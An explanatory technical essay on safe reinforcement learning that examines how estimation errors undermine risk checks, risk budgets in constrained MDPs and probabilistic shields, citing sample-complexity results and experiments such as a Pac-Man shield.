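Finding the policy with the best average over fixed models is NP-hard even with two equally likely models, a result that Benyamine and colleagues credit to a 2007 thesis by Le Tallec. Percentile optimisation is also NP-hard. Robust planning, the strictest of the three standards, is much easier if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the worst transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. It then takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor and the usual shapes of set.

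This makes the planner extra cautious. Suppose a route crosses ten different planks, each with a fall probability between 0 and 2%, all values equally plausible. The average risk for the route is 9.6%. A rectangular set includes the model in which every plank is at 2%, so the robust figure is 18%. If the planks' fall probabilities are independent, that model is very improbable, and the 95th percentile of the risk is only about 12%. If the planks all share one unknown fall probability, the 95th percentile is 17.5%, so the robust figure is barely exaggerated.

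Researchers have tried to exclude such improbable combinations, but this usually makes the problem computationally hard again. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can deviate from their normal behaviour at once. The basic version, in which the planner doesn't react to deviations, is NP-hard even if the possible probabilities in each state form a single line segment. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead uses tractable robust MDPs to approximate the percentile. The approximation errs toward caution because, if a set contains 95% of the belief, the worst risk in the set cannot be lower than the 95th percentile.

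*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* explains that Delage and Mannor approximate the best percentile by choosing the policy with the best average value, estimated with the second-order correction described above. With enough data, this policy comes close to the best percentile, and the guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of $N$, the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. During exploration some actions are always untried, so $N$ is zero and the guarantee provides no useful bound.

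Chen and Bowling's method, also covered in the survey, draws models from the belief and scores a policy by its average performance over the worst few. If it draws 100 models and uses the worst 5, the score is close to the average over the worst 5% of the belief. Their algorithm has a proven error bound, but when the transition probabilities are uncertain, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the plan because the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

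All these results concern finding the best policy, but a safety check usually evaluates a finished plan, which is much easier. For one class of robust problems, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that evaluating a given policy takes polynomial time, while finding the best one is NP-hard. It also shows that gradient methods for these problems can get stuck at policies that are only locally optimal, which makes these methods less attractive.

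A check can bound a percentile of the failure probability by sampling. It draws 59 models from the belief, computes the plan's failure probability in each, and compares the highest with the limit. Since $0.95^{59}$ is less than 0.05, the highest of the 59 has a more than 95% chance of being at or above the 95th percentile, provided that the planner did not use the same 59 models to choose the plan. This takes about 59 times as much computation as the plug-in check, but the runs can go in parallel. Moldovan and Abbeel could not use this shortcut so easily, because their check also has to find the return policy. For a plan that specifies every action, computing time seems a poor reason to plug in a point estimate.

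### The choice of belief or set

A more serious objection is that the answers depend on a belief or a set that somebody has to choose. The machine in the hazardous state shows how much. All three beliefs in this table have a mean of 1/2 for $x$:

| Belief about $x$ | Average model | Average over models | 95th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1.82 | 2.56 | 6.90 | 10 |
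| Anything from 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.82 | 1.93 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| From 0 to 1, after staying 500 times in 1,000 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 10 |

The first two rows differ only in what the designer ruled out beforehand, yet the worst case changes by a factor of more than three, while the average over models changes by about a third. A more cautious check is therefore more sensitive to assumptions about extreme models, which are the assumptions that data support least.

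In the last row, a thousand observations have removed nearly all the doubt about $x$, but the worst case is still 10 because no finite amount of data makes $x=0.999$ impossible under this belief. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "useless" for the Dirichlet distribution, the standard belief about transition probabilities, for this reason. A robust planner therefore has to restrict the set of models it considers, for example to a confidence set. Bertuccelli and colleagues, whom the survey cites, keep only a few models placed around the mean, at distances that shrink as the belief narrows.

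The objection also applies to the plug-in check, which uses a belief with no spread. Its result is 1.82 in every row because it ignores what varies between the rows. A designer who is unsure which belief to use can at least compute the risk under several and see whether the plan passes under all of them.

Still, no risk measure corrects for a belief that gives the true model almost no weight. A 95th percentile covers 95% of that belief, and the true risk can be far above it. According to the survey, an often mentioned limitation of Bayesian methods is that they need a correct prior, the belief held before any data. In 2010, Fard and Pineau derived error bounds that remain valid when the prior is wrong, by measuring how well the prior agrees with the training data. Six years later, the survey described work of this kind as still mostly theoretical, with few experiments.

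## Risk budgets: why the optimiser favours underestimated hazards

In practice, a planner usually searches for the best plan that will pass the safety check, using the same estimates as the check. An error that makes a dangerous plan look safe makes the planner more likely to choose it, while an error that makes a plan look too dangerous leads the planner to drop it. A plug-in check is therefore less reliable for plans chosen by an optimiser than for plans fixed beforehand.

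### A budget for the whole mission

The standard model for such a search is the constrained MDP. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe a version in which the agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps. Every action has an expected cost to the main objective and an expected harm. With a reward in place of the cost, the planner's problem is

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi\le b$$

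where $V_r^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $V_c^\pi$ is its expected total harm and $b$ is the budget. If a crash counts as one unit of harm and ends the episode, $V_c^\pi$ is the failure probability and $b$ is a risk limit for the whole mission. The drone planner's limit applied to each action separately, so the risks could add up over a flight. A budget for the mission rules that out, provided the probabilities are right.

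Ordinary dynamic programming can fail here, because the best action in one state may depend on how much of the budget the policy spends elsewhere. The planner can work instead with $q_h(s,a)$, the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The total harm is then a plain sum, $\sum q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$, where $c_h(s,a)$ is the expected harm of the action at that step, and the total reward has the same form. The $q$ values can't be negative, they have to match the starting state, and the probability of being in a state has to equal the probability of arriving there:

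$$\sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s',a',s)\,q_{h-1}(s',a')$$

All of these conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program. To recover the policy, the planner divides each $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for that state, which gives the probability of choosing $a$ there. The best policy may have to choose actions at random, because mixing a risky action with a safe one lets the planner use up the budget exactly.

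### Two routes and fifty trials

Suppose a robot has a fast route that fails 20% of the time and a slow one that never fails, and its risk budget is 5%. If it takes the fast route with probability $x$, its risk is $0.2x$. The best policy is to take the fast route 25% of the time, which uses the whole budget.

The planner doesn't know the 20%. If 50 trials of the fast route show 6 failures, the estimate is 12%, and the linear program sets $x=0.05/0.12$, or 42%. The computed risk is exactly 5%, but the true risk is $0.42\times0.2$, or 8.3%. In general, if $p$ is the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the true risk is

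$$b\times\frac{p}{\hat p}$$

as long as $\hat p$ is above the budget. (If it is below, the robot always takes the fast route.) Any underestimate of $p$ therefore breaks the budget. An overestimate makes the robot use the slow route more than it needs to.

Over many data sets of 50 trials, the planner breaks the budget in 44% of cases, namely whenever the trials show nine failures or fewer. Collecting more data makes the excess smaller but doesn't make it rarer:

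| Trials | Chance that the true risk exceeds 5% | True risk if the estimate is one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 7.0% |
| 500 | 48% | 5.5% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 5.1% |

The chance rises slightly because an estimate of exactly 20%, which is harmless, becomes less likely with more trials. With 5,000 trials the excess is probably too small to matter. With 50 trials it matters, and the errors don't cancel out, since the true risk averaged over all data sets is 5.5%.

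This happens mostly because of where the plan sits relative to the budget. If an engineer had fixed $x$ at 15% beforehand, the true risk would be 3%, and no estimation error could push it over the limit. The optimiser instead moves the plan to the boundary, where there is no room for error. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) describes the same problem for optimisation in general, where a solution on the boundary of an estimated constraint violates the true one with significant probability. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) shows similarly for objectives that the chance of the chosen solution looking better than it is doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

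### Choosing among many options

The two-route planner relies on only one uncertain estimate. With more options, a planner that searches for the lowest risk is more likely to choose an action whose risk is underestimated. Suppose there are ten actions, each with a true risk of 10%, and the robot has tried each one 20 times. A given action has a 12% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. The planner then picks such an action and computes a risk of zero, as it did for the plank. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is 1.4%, a seventh of the true risk.

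With a limit of 5%, an action passes a plug-in check if it has failed at most once in its 20 trials. An action chosen before the trials passes 39% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 99.3%, so a planner that searches for a passing action will almost always find one, even though all ten have a true failure probability above the limit.

An MDP with ten states and two actions in each has 1,024 policies that assign one action to each state. Their estimated risks come from the same data, and the errors tend to be correlated. The planner therefore favours underestimated risks less strongly than it would with 1,024 independent estimates, but it still chooses among many estimates with different errors.

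Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts rank alternatives by estimates such as net present value. In one of their examples, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that alternative should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the bias to Jensen's inequality, which also explained the errors of the average model. If a planner picks the option with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate is on average no higher than the option's true cost.

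The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to some of their simulated figures. If nine of the ten actions failed half the time and only one failed 10% of the time, the planner would nearly always pick the right one, and its estimate of the chosen action's failure probability would average about 10%.

Calculating a policy's value from estimated transition probabilities gives a biased result even when the policy is fixed, so this bias is separate from the problem of selection. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), Mannor, Simester and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the result is typically much larger than the bias, and concluded that correcting the bias isn't useful. In a mail-order firm's records, the standard deviation of the estimated profit per customer was still about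 5% of the profit with 1.5 million transactions. The journal version, *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates* (2007), gives formulas for the bias and standard deviation, which an analyst can use to derive confidence intervals.

The result assumes that nobody chose the policy by looking at the estimates. In the example with ten actions, every estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. The planner picks the action with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is on average 8.6 points too low. Correcting each estimate separately for bias would change nothing here, because the bias comes from picking the lowest of several noisy estimates.

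Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate toward what the analyst believed before seeing the data. How well this works depends on that belief. With Laplace's formula, an action with no failures in 20 trials still passes a 5% limit, as the plank did. If the planner instead started with a belief equivalent to 20 failures in 200 earlier trials, the estimate would be 20/220, or 9.1%, and the action would fail the check.

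### Tightening the budget

The usual repair is to plan with a smaller budget $b-\Delta$, where the margin $\Delta$ covers the estimation error. For the two routes, the planner can do this by replacing the estimate with its upper limit at 95% confidence. After 6 failures in 50 trials the limit is 22.3%, so the robot takes the fast route 22% of the time and its true risk is 4.5%. Under the original estimate, this plan's risk would be 2.7%, so using the upper limit is equivalent to cutting the budget from 5% to 2.7%. Over repeated data sets, the true risk now exceeds the 5% budget in 4.8% of cases instead of 44%.

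The margin makes the robot slower on average because it takes the fast route less often. If the trials happen to show the correct failure rate, 10 in 50, the robot takes the fast route about 16% of the time instead of 25%. With 1,000 failures in 5,000 trials, it takes that route about 24% of the time, so most of the slowdown disappears as data come in.

When a planner chooses among many options, the margin has to hold for all of them at once, because nobody knows in advance which one it will pick. For the ten actions, this means dividing the permitted 5% error by ten. The upper limit for an action with no failures in 20 trials then rises from 13.9% to 23.3%, and the planner correctly rejects all ten. According to *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, most approaches to optimisation with estimated constraints rely on this kind of reasoning, though only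 the chosen solution has to meet the true constraint.

A less wasteful method is to choose an action with one set of data and test it with another. Since the planner didn't use the new data to choose, an ordinary confidence limit for one action is enough, and 59 new trials without a failure would certify the 5% limit at 95% confidence. An action with a 10% risk would pass this test only about 0.2% of the time. But if each failure destroys a robot, these trials may be too expensive.

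### How much data a strict budget needs

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that a plug-in planner with a margin can meet its budget, and derives how many samples it needs. The planner draws the same number of samples for each pair of $S$ states and $A$ actions, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and solves the constrained problem as if the estimated model were exact. It allows for estimation error only in the constraint.

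They consider two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed it at all. Both require its reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total number of samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

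The relaxed figure matches the figure for planning with no constraint. The strict figure also depends on $\zeta$, the slack (or Slater constant), which is the gap between the budget and the harm of the safest possible policy. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no other method can do much better in the worst case.

The margin for the strict case is $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta/20$ in the theorem, although the proof sketch has 40 instead of 20. If the estimated harm of the chosen policy is at most $b-\Delta$ and the estimate is off by at most $\Delta$, the true harm is at most $b$. The full proof sets aside part of the margin because the planner solves the problem only approximately. The margin also reduces reward, by an amount that depends on how much reward each unit of budget adds, which can be as high as about $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. With little slack, the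 margin has to be tiny, and the planner needs a great deal of data to justify it.

In the example with two routes, the slow route never fails, so the slack is 5 points. If the slow route failed 4.9% of the time, the slack would be 0.1 points, and the bound would rise by a factor of 2,500 because it contains $1/\zeta^2$. With no slack, the bound is infinite.

The proof also has to account for selection, since an error bound for a fixed policy doesn't cover a policy that the planner chose using the data. Vaswani and colleagues give harm a penalty weight $\lambda$, solve an ordinary MDP with the weighted penalty included in the reward, adjust $\lambda$ and repeat. They round $\lambda$ to a finite grid and add small random amounts to the rewards, so that with high probability each value on the grid has a single best policy in the estimated model. The error bound then only has to hold for one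 policy per grid point. The final policy is a random choice among the resulting policies.

The theorem shows how the need for data grows, but it isn't a practical guide to sample sizes. For a problem with ten states, two actions, a discount of 0.9 and $\delta$ at 1%, with $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ both equal to 1 on a scale where total reward and harm can reach 10, the constants in the proof sketch give a requirement of roughly a trillion samples of every action in every state. A real planner would probably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

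The theorem also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the reward and harm of every action are known, though Vaswani and colleagues say that learning them would not affect the leading terms of the bound. The slack must be positive, and the planner needs either its value or some extra samples to estimate it. Most importantly, the planner must have a generative model, which is a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. A robot at the edge of a gully has no such simulator. To collect the same data, it would have to perform every dangerous action many times, and the theorem covers only the safety of the final policy, not the harm done while gathering the data.

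### Keeping to the budget while learning

Online methods collect their data by acting. In the main algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, the agent builds a confidence set from its observations before each episode, then follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable model in the set. This loosens the risk budget, because the agent estimates harm at the lower end of each error margin, whereas a safety check would use the upper end.

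The reason for this is that the truly best policy always stays among the permitted ones, and the agent has an incentive to try what it doesn't yet know. However, it may exceed the budget while it learns. Efroni and colleagues prove that the total excess over $K$ episodes grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms and a constant term. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total excess is about ten times as large, so the bound on the average excess per episode falls to about a tenth.

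Two of the faster algorithms have a proven bound only on the net excess, in which an episode below the budget offsets one above it. An agent that alternates between episodes with a 10% risk and episodes with no risk has a net excess of zero against a 5% budget, even though it exceeds the budget in every other episode.

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the upper end of the uncertainty range for harm and the favourable end for reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their first algorithm stays within the budget in every episode. It requires a policy already known to be strictly within the budget, and that policy's expected harm. The agent starts by repeating this safe policy. It tries others only when its uncertainty margins are narrow enough that the safe policy's expected harm, computed with the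 margins added, is below the midpoint between its true expected harm and the budget.

There can be many of these first episodes. The bound on their number is proportional to $H^4S^3A$, divided by the square of the safe policy's slack if the slack is at most 1. With ten steps ($H$), ten states ($S$), two actions ($A$) and a slack of 1, this gives 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

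Their second algorithm requires a level of harm below the budget that some policy is known to achieve, but not the policy itself. It can exceed the budget in early episodes, but the net excess stays below a constant however long the agent runs. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, keep the stronger guarantee that no episode exceeds the budget, and use tighter estimates to reduce the reward lost during learning. For long runs, their bound on this loss is smaller than the 2021 bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{HS}$. The gap between the budget and the harm of a safe baseline policy is still in the bound's denominator.

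Three papers from 2025 extend the simulator results to other kinds of problem. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* handles several constraints by tightening all of them, and measures the slack by the constraint with the least room. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* applies the same two standards and notion of slack to MDPs with a linear structure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* covers missions without a fixed end, where the average reward per step counts, and proves a lower bound that again contains $1/\zeta^2$.

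Liu, Li and Yang (2026) met the strict standard without a simulator in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. Their agent plans with a budget lowered by $\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$ and needs $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues when that bound is converted to episodes, so in this setting acting in the world takes about as much data as querying a simulator. Liu and colleagues assume the agent knows the slack.

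The "zero violation" theorem guarantees only that the expected harm of the agent's policies, averaged over all $K$ episodes, stays within the budget. The final policy picks one of these policies at random, so its expected harm equals that average. Early policies may still exceed the budget if later ones fall far enough below it.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Guarantee, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
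| Efroni and colleagues, main algorithm | some policy within the budget exists | total excess grows as $\sqrt K$ |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, first algorithm | a strictly safe policy and its expected harm | no episode exceeds the budget |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, second algorithm | a level of harm below the budget that some policy achieves | net excess stays below a constant |
| Yu and colleagues | a safe baseline policy | no episode exceeds the budget |
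| Liu, Li and Yang | the amount of slack | the final mixture is within the budget |

All five limit expected harm, so an agent can crash and still stay within its budget. A budget of 5% allows about 500 crashes in 10,000 episodes. The theorems also assume that every episode starts afresh. This is reasonable for a simulator or a large fleet of cheap machines, but not for a single rover, which can't start another episode after falling into a crater.

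For a real machine, the safe policy would normally be the existing controller, and someone has to show that it has slack, meaning that its risk is below the budget. If the budget is 5% and the controller has completed 59 missions without a failure, the upper limit on its risk at 95% confidence is also about 5%, which leaves practically no proven slack. After 299 missions without a failure, the limit is 1%, which leaves the learner 4 percentage points of slack. Liu, Zhou and colleagues show that their first algorithm doesn't need to know the safe policy's harm exactly, but it still needs a policy that really is strictly safe.

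## Action filters computed from an estimated model

A risk budget limits a complete policy, so a planner needs the whole policy before it can check whether the budget is met. An action filter runs at each step while the program is running. It computes the probability that each available action will lead to an unsafe state and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The program may choose freely among the remaining actions, so a filter also suits a learner whose policy keeps changing. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes shielding as a method that ensures provable safety, but such a proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the shield's model is accurate.

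### A shield for Pac-Man

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the main test is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch him. The method has four steps:

1. Watch the ghosts in small mazes and count their moves. The share of times a ghost made a move becomes the probability of that move. To save data, the counts pool positions that look alike from the ghost's point of view, such as all those where the player is near and to the north.
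2. Combine these probabilities with the map of the maze into an MDP.
3. For each action $a$, compute $v(a)$, the lowest probability of capture that the player can still achieve after taking it.
4. Allow $a$ if $\delta\,v(a)\le v_{\min}$, where $v_{\min}$ is the value of the safest action.

Here $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it blocks nothing. At 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, so the limit is 2% if the safest action has a 1% risk and 80% if it has a 40% risk. The player always has a move because the shield never blocks the safest action, but the shield sets no absolute limit on risk.

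The value $v(a)$ also assumes that the player makes the safest moves afterwards. The learner may make less safe ones, and Jansen and colleagues point out that a series of bad choices can lead to capture with high probability. The drone planner had the same problem, since its limit applied to one action at a time.

The shield uses the counted probabilities as if they were exact. The 2020 paper groups its approach with work that assumes the relevant dynamics are known. An earlier preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), says the results are valid only as far as the model is good, and mentions that Hoeffding's inequality could be used to work out how much data is enough. But the rule in step 4 uses neither the amount of data nor an error margin.

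The preprint reports these results for the first 300 training games:

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends only when the player collects every dot or a ghost catches him. The shielded player therefore still lost 16% of the games in the smallest maze and all of them in the largest, though he collected far more dots first. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

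Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses against three or four ghosts to the shield's ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. Another likely cause is that the shield computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. A player in a corridor with a ghost at each end can escape either one by running toward the other, so both separate risks can be low even when capture is certain. The shield also allowed riskier moves whenever the player stopped making progress. The experiment did not compare this shield with one that used the ghosts' true probabilities, so it doesn't show how much harm the estimation errors did.

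### How model errors add up

One reason Jansen and colleagues give for the short horizon is that model errors accumulate over a longer one. To see how fast they accumulate, suppose that for every state and action, the estimated distribution over next states is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

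Now imagine two robots that start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the real world and one in the model. As long as they are in the same state, they take the same action. Because their two distributions overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$, we can draw their next states jointly, so that they land in the same state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ and each robot on its own still moves with the right probabilities. After $H$ steps, they are still together with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. If they have never separated, either both have failed or neither has. The true failure probability $\rho$ and the estimate $\hat\rho$ therefore satisfy

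$$|\rho-\hat\rho|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\;\le\;H\varepsilon$$

This holds for every policy, and so also for the lowest risk over all policies, which is what a shield computes.

With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error is at most 10 percentage points, or 9.5 by the middle expression. If each of the 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of a crash and the model estimates that chance as zero, the true risk is 9.5% and the estimated risk is zero. A filter with a 5% limit would wrongly approve the plan, even though no single probability in the model is off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

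### Five million visits, and when fewer are enough

Hoeffding's inequality says how often the robot must try an action to get within $\varepsilon$. For any one set of next states, the chance that its observed share in $n$ visits exceeds its true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $k$ possible next states there are $2^k-2$ sets to consider, leaving out the empty set and the full one. Adding up their error chances and setting the total to 5% gives

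$$n=\frac{\ln\left((2^k-2)/0.05\right)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about five million visits for a single action in a single state. Reducing the possible error over 100 steps from 10 percentage points to 1 would take a hundred times as many.

Real filters usually need far less data, because the calculation is conservative in several ways. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread, which occurs when an event has a probability of one half. Crashes are normally rare, and the observed share of a rare event varies much less. Suppose the true crash probability of an action is 0.1% and the estimate should be at most 0.05 percentage points too low, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires six million visits, while Bernstein's inequality, which takes the spread into account, requires about 28,000. If no crash occurs, 2,995 visits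 are enough to conclude with the same confidence that the crash probability is below 0.1%.

The calculation also requires accuracy about differences that don't matter. Suppose an action can lead to ten places, and the risk of a later crash is between 2% and 4% in all of them. Mistaking one place for another then changes the estimated risk by at most 2 percentage points, so a total variation error of 5% changes it by at most 0.1 points. The general bound guarantees the same accuracy only if the total variation error is 0.1%. About 2,000 visits are enough to reduce the error to 5%, but this smaller sample is sufficient only if somebody knows that the action can't lead straight to a crash.

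Finally, the bound assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If a route consists of 100 different actions with independent estimates, each typically off by 0.1 points, the errors partly cancel and the total is typically off by about 1 point. They do not cancel if the robot repeats one action 100 times. They also cancel less if a planner chose the route for its low estimated risk, since this favours actions whose risk is underestimated.

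### Paths that the data never showed

Transitions that never occurred in the data need separate treatment, because omitting one from the model can hide a danger entirely. If a path to failure includes an omitted transition, the model gives the whole path a probability of zero, however accurately it estimates the other transitions.

Suppose a ghost turns round in a corridor 2% of the time. There is a 13% chance that it never does so in 100 observations, in which case the estimated risk of following close behind it is zero. Jansen and colleagues' shield makes this worse because its limit on risk is a multiple of the lowest estimated risk, so the limit is also zero. The shield would block a side corridor with an estimated risk of 0.1% and force the player to follow the ghost. An absolute limit would at least have left the side corridor open.

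The cautious remedy is to assume that any action can lead to a crash and to use the upper confidence limit for the probability of one. To certify that 100 repetitions of an action carry at most a 5% total chance of a crash, the robot needs about 5,800 earlier trials of that action without a crash. A filter that follows this rule will block nearly everything at first, so designers supply some knowledge about which transitions can occur.

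In 2020, Roderick and colleagues gave their agent a minimum probability $\tau$ and assumed that every transition either never happens or has a probability of at least $\tau$. Once the error margin for an action is smaller than $\tau$, the agent can rule out any next state it has never observed, because a possible one would have a probability above the margin. If $\tau$ is 1%, trying the action 299 times gives at least a 95% chance of seeing any given possible transition at least once. If the designer sets $\tau$ too high, the agent can declare a rare but real danger impossible.

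To collect such data safely, the agent uses the analogies described earlier between harmless actions and similar ones elsewhere. It maintains a set of actions it has proved safe and adds an action only when it has also established a way back. It then explores where doing so could give it access to the route that looks best under optimistic assumptions. For the agent to reach near-optimal rewards, every step of a return path must have a counterpart in the known safe set that differs by at most $\tau/4$.

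The theorem requires the agent to count visits to each action up to a number proportional to $|S|/\tilde\varepsilon^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is at most $1/H^2$. $H$ depends on travel times within the safe set and on how far ahead the agent must plan. For 100 states and an $H$ of 100, that is at least ten billion visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight figure.

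Roderick and colleagues tested their method in two much smaller simulations. One is a grid with five islands among dangerous cells, where the agent must jump between islands. The other is a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, in which a bad jump can make a fall unavoidable. Actions count as analogous if they happen near each other in the grid, or on the same type of surface in the game. They report that their agent improved on existing methods in either safety or the amount of exploration, with five trials per method. Because they designed the analogies to fit the simulations, the results show that the method can work when the similarity measure is right, but not what happens when it is wrong.

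### Shields built from intervals

A more direct repair keeps the shield and replaces each estimated probability with an interval. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a program that has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. For an action with $n$ records, each interval extends from the estimate by

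$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2n}}$$

in both directions, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error divided by the number of transitions in the model. The shield then computes the risk of every action under the worst probabilities within the intervals, as in a robust MDP, and blocks the action if the result exceeds a limit $\theta$.

By the theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action the shield allows also meets the limit in the true MDP. The theorem assumes the program is given the unsafe states and the existing transitions, so no path to failure can be missing from the model. Every existing transition gets a probability interval above zero, even if it never occurred in the data.

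A policy that takes only allowed actions can still exceed $\theta$ over a whole run, because the theorem, like the Pac-Man shield, assumes the safest possible choices after the action, and it doesn't count risks already taken. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. Where none does, the shield falls back on the actions closest to the limit, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

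The fallback is probably common when data are scarce. One of the four benchmarks is listed as having 50 states, four actions and four possible next states per action. For a model of that size, at the 90% confidence level used in the experiments, $\eta$ is 49 points after 20 records and falls to 10 points after 484. Another benchmark, a small Pac-Man maze, has 118,000 states and a limit of 1%. An action in the maze that can lead straight to capture needs at least 80,000 records without a capture to meet that limit.

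Even so, the shield helped. Galesloot and colleagues added it to two existing learning methods and repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different data. In the Pac-Man maze, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the amount of data. In a grid with holes in the ice, a policy with a negative average reward can fall in, and the shielded methods almost never produced such a policy. With little data, they avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With plenty of data, they did as well as the unshielded methods. Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from these rewards, but a positive average reward doesn't rule out an occasional fall.

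### A shield that learns as it goes

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a program that acts while it learns. It also assumes that the transitions are known but their probabilities are not. By default, its method recomputes the shield after every 1,000 episodes. The paper compares a plug-in shield with two kinds of interval shield. One uses Hoeffding's inequality. The other, which is the default, starts with a wide interval for each transition probability and moves its ends toward the observed frequency as data come in, but it has no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

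For an action that either succeeds or crashes, the formulas give these values when no crash has occurred. (For the default interval, the calculation assumes a starting upper end of 100%.)

| Clean trials | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Point estimate used by Brorholt and colleagues | 24% | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| Upper end of their default interval | 33% | 4.8% | 0.50% |
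| Hoeffding upper limit, 95% confidence | 27% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact upper limit, 95% confidence | 13.9% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

Their point estimate is higher than the exact upper limit in every column. It is calculated as if the program had already seen each possible next state nine times, so a crash that has never happened still raises it considerably. This plug-in shield errs toward caution, at least for rare crashes. In a test where an ant has to get past a predator, the program with the plug-in shield hardly left its starting area, while both interval shields let it find the goal. Whether a plug-in filter is too lenient or too strict depends largely on what the designer adds to the counts.

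Brorholt and colleagues used five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. In most of them, the default shield allowed about as many accidents during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. How much reward it cost depended strongly on the number of steps the shield looked ahead. In one environment, the program chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, risky one, each 100 steps long. In another, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The limit was 5% in both:

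| Steps ahead | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe runs | Gravity well: reward | Gravity well: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
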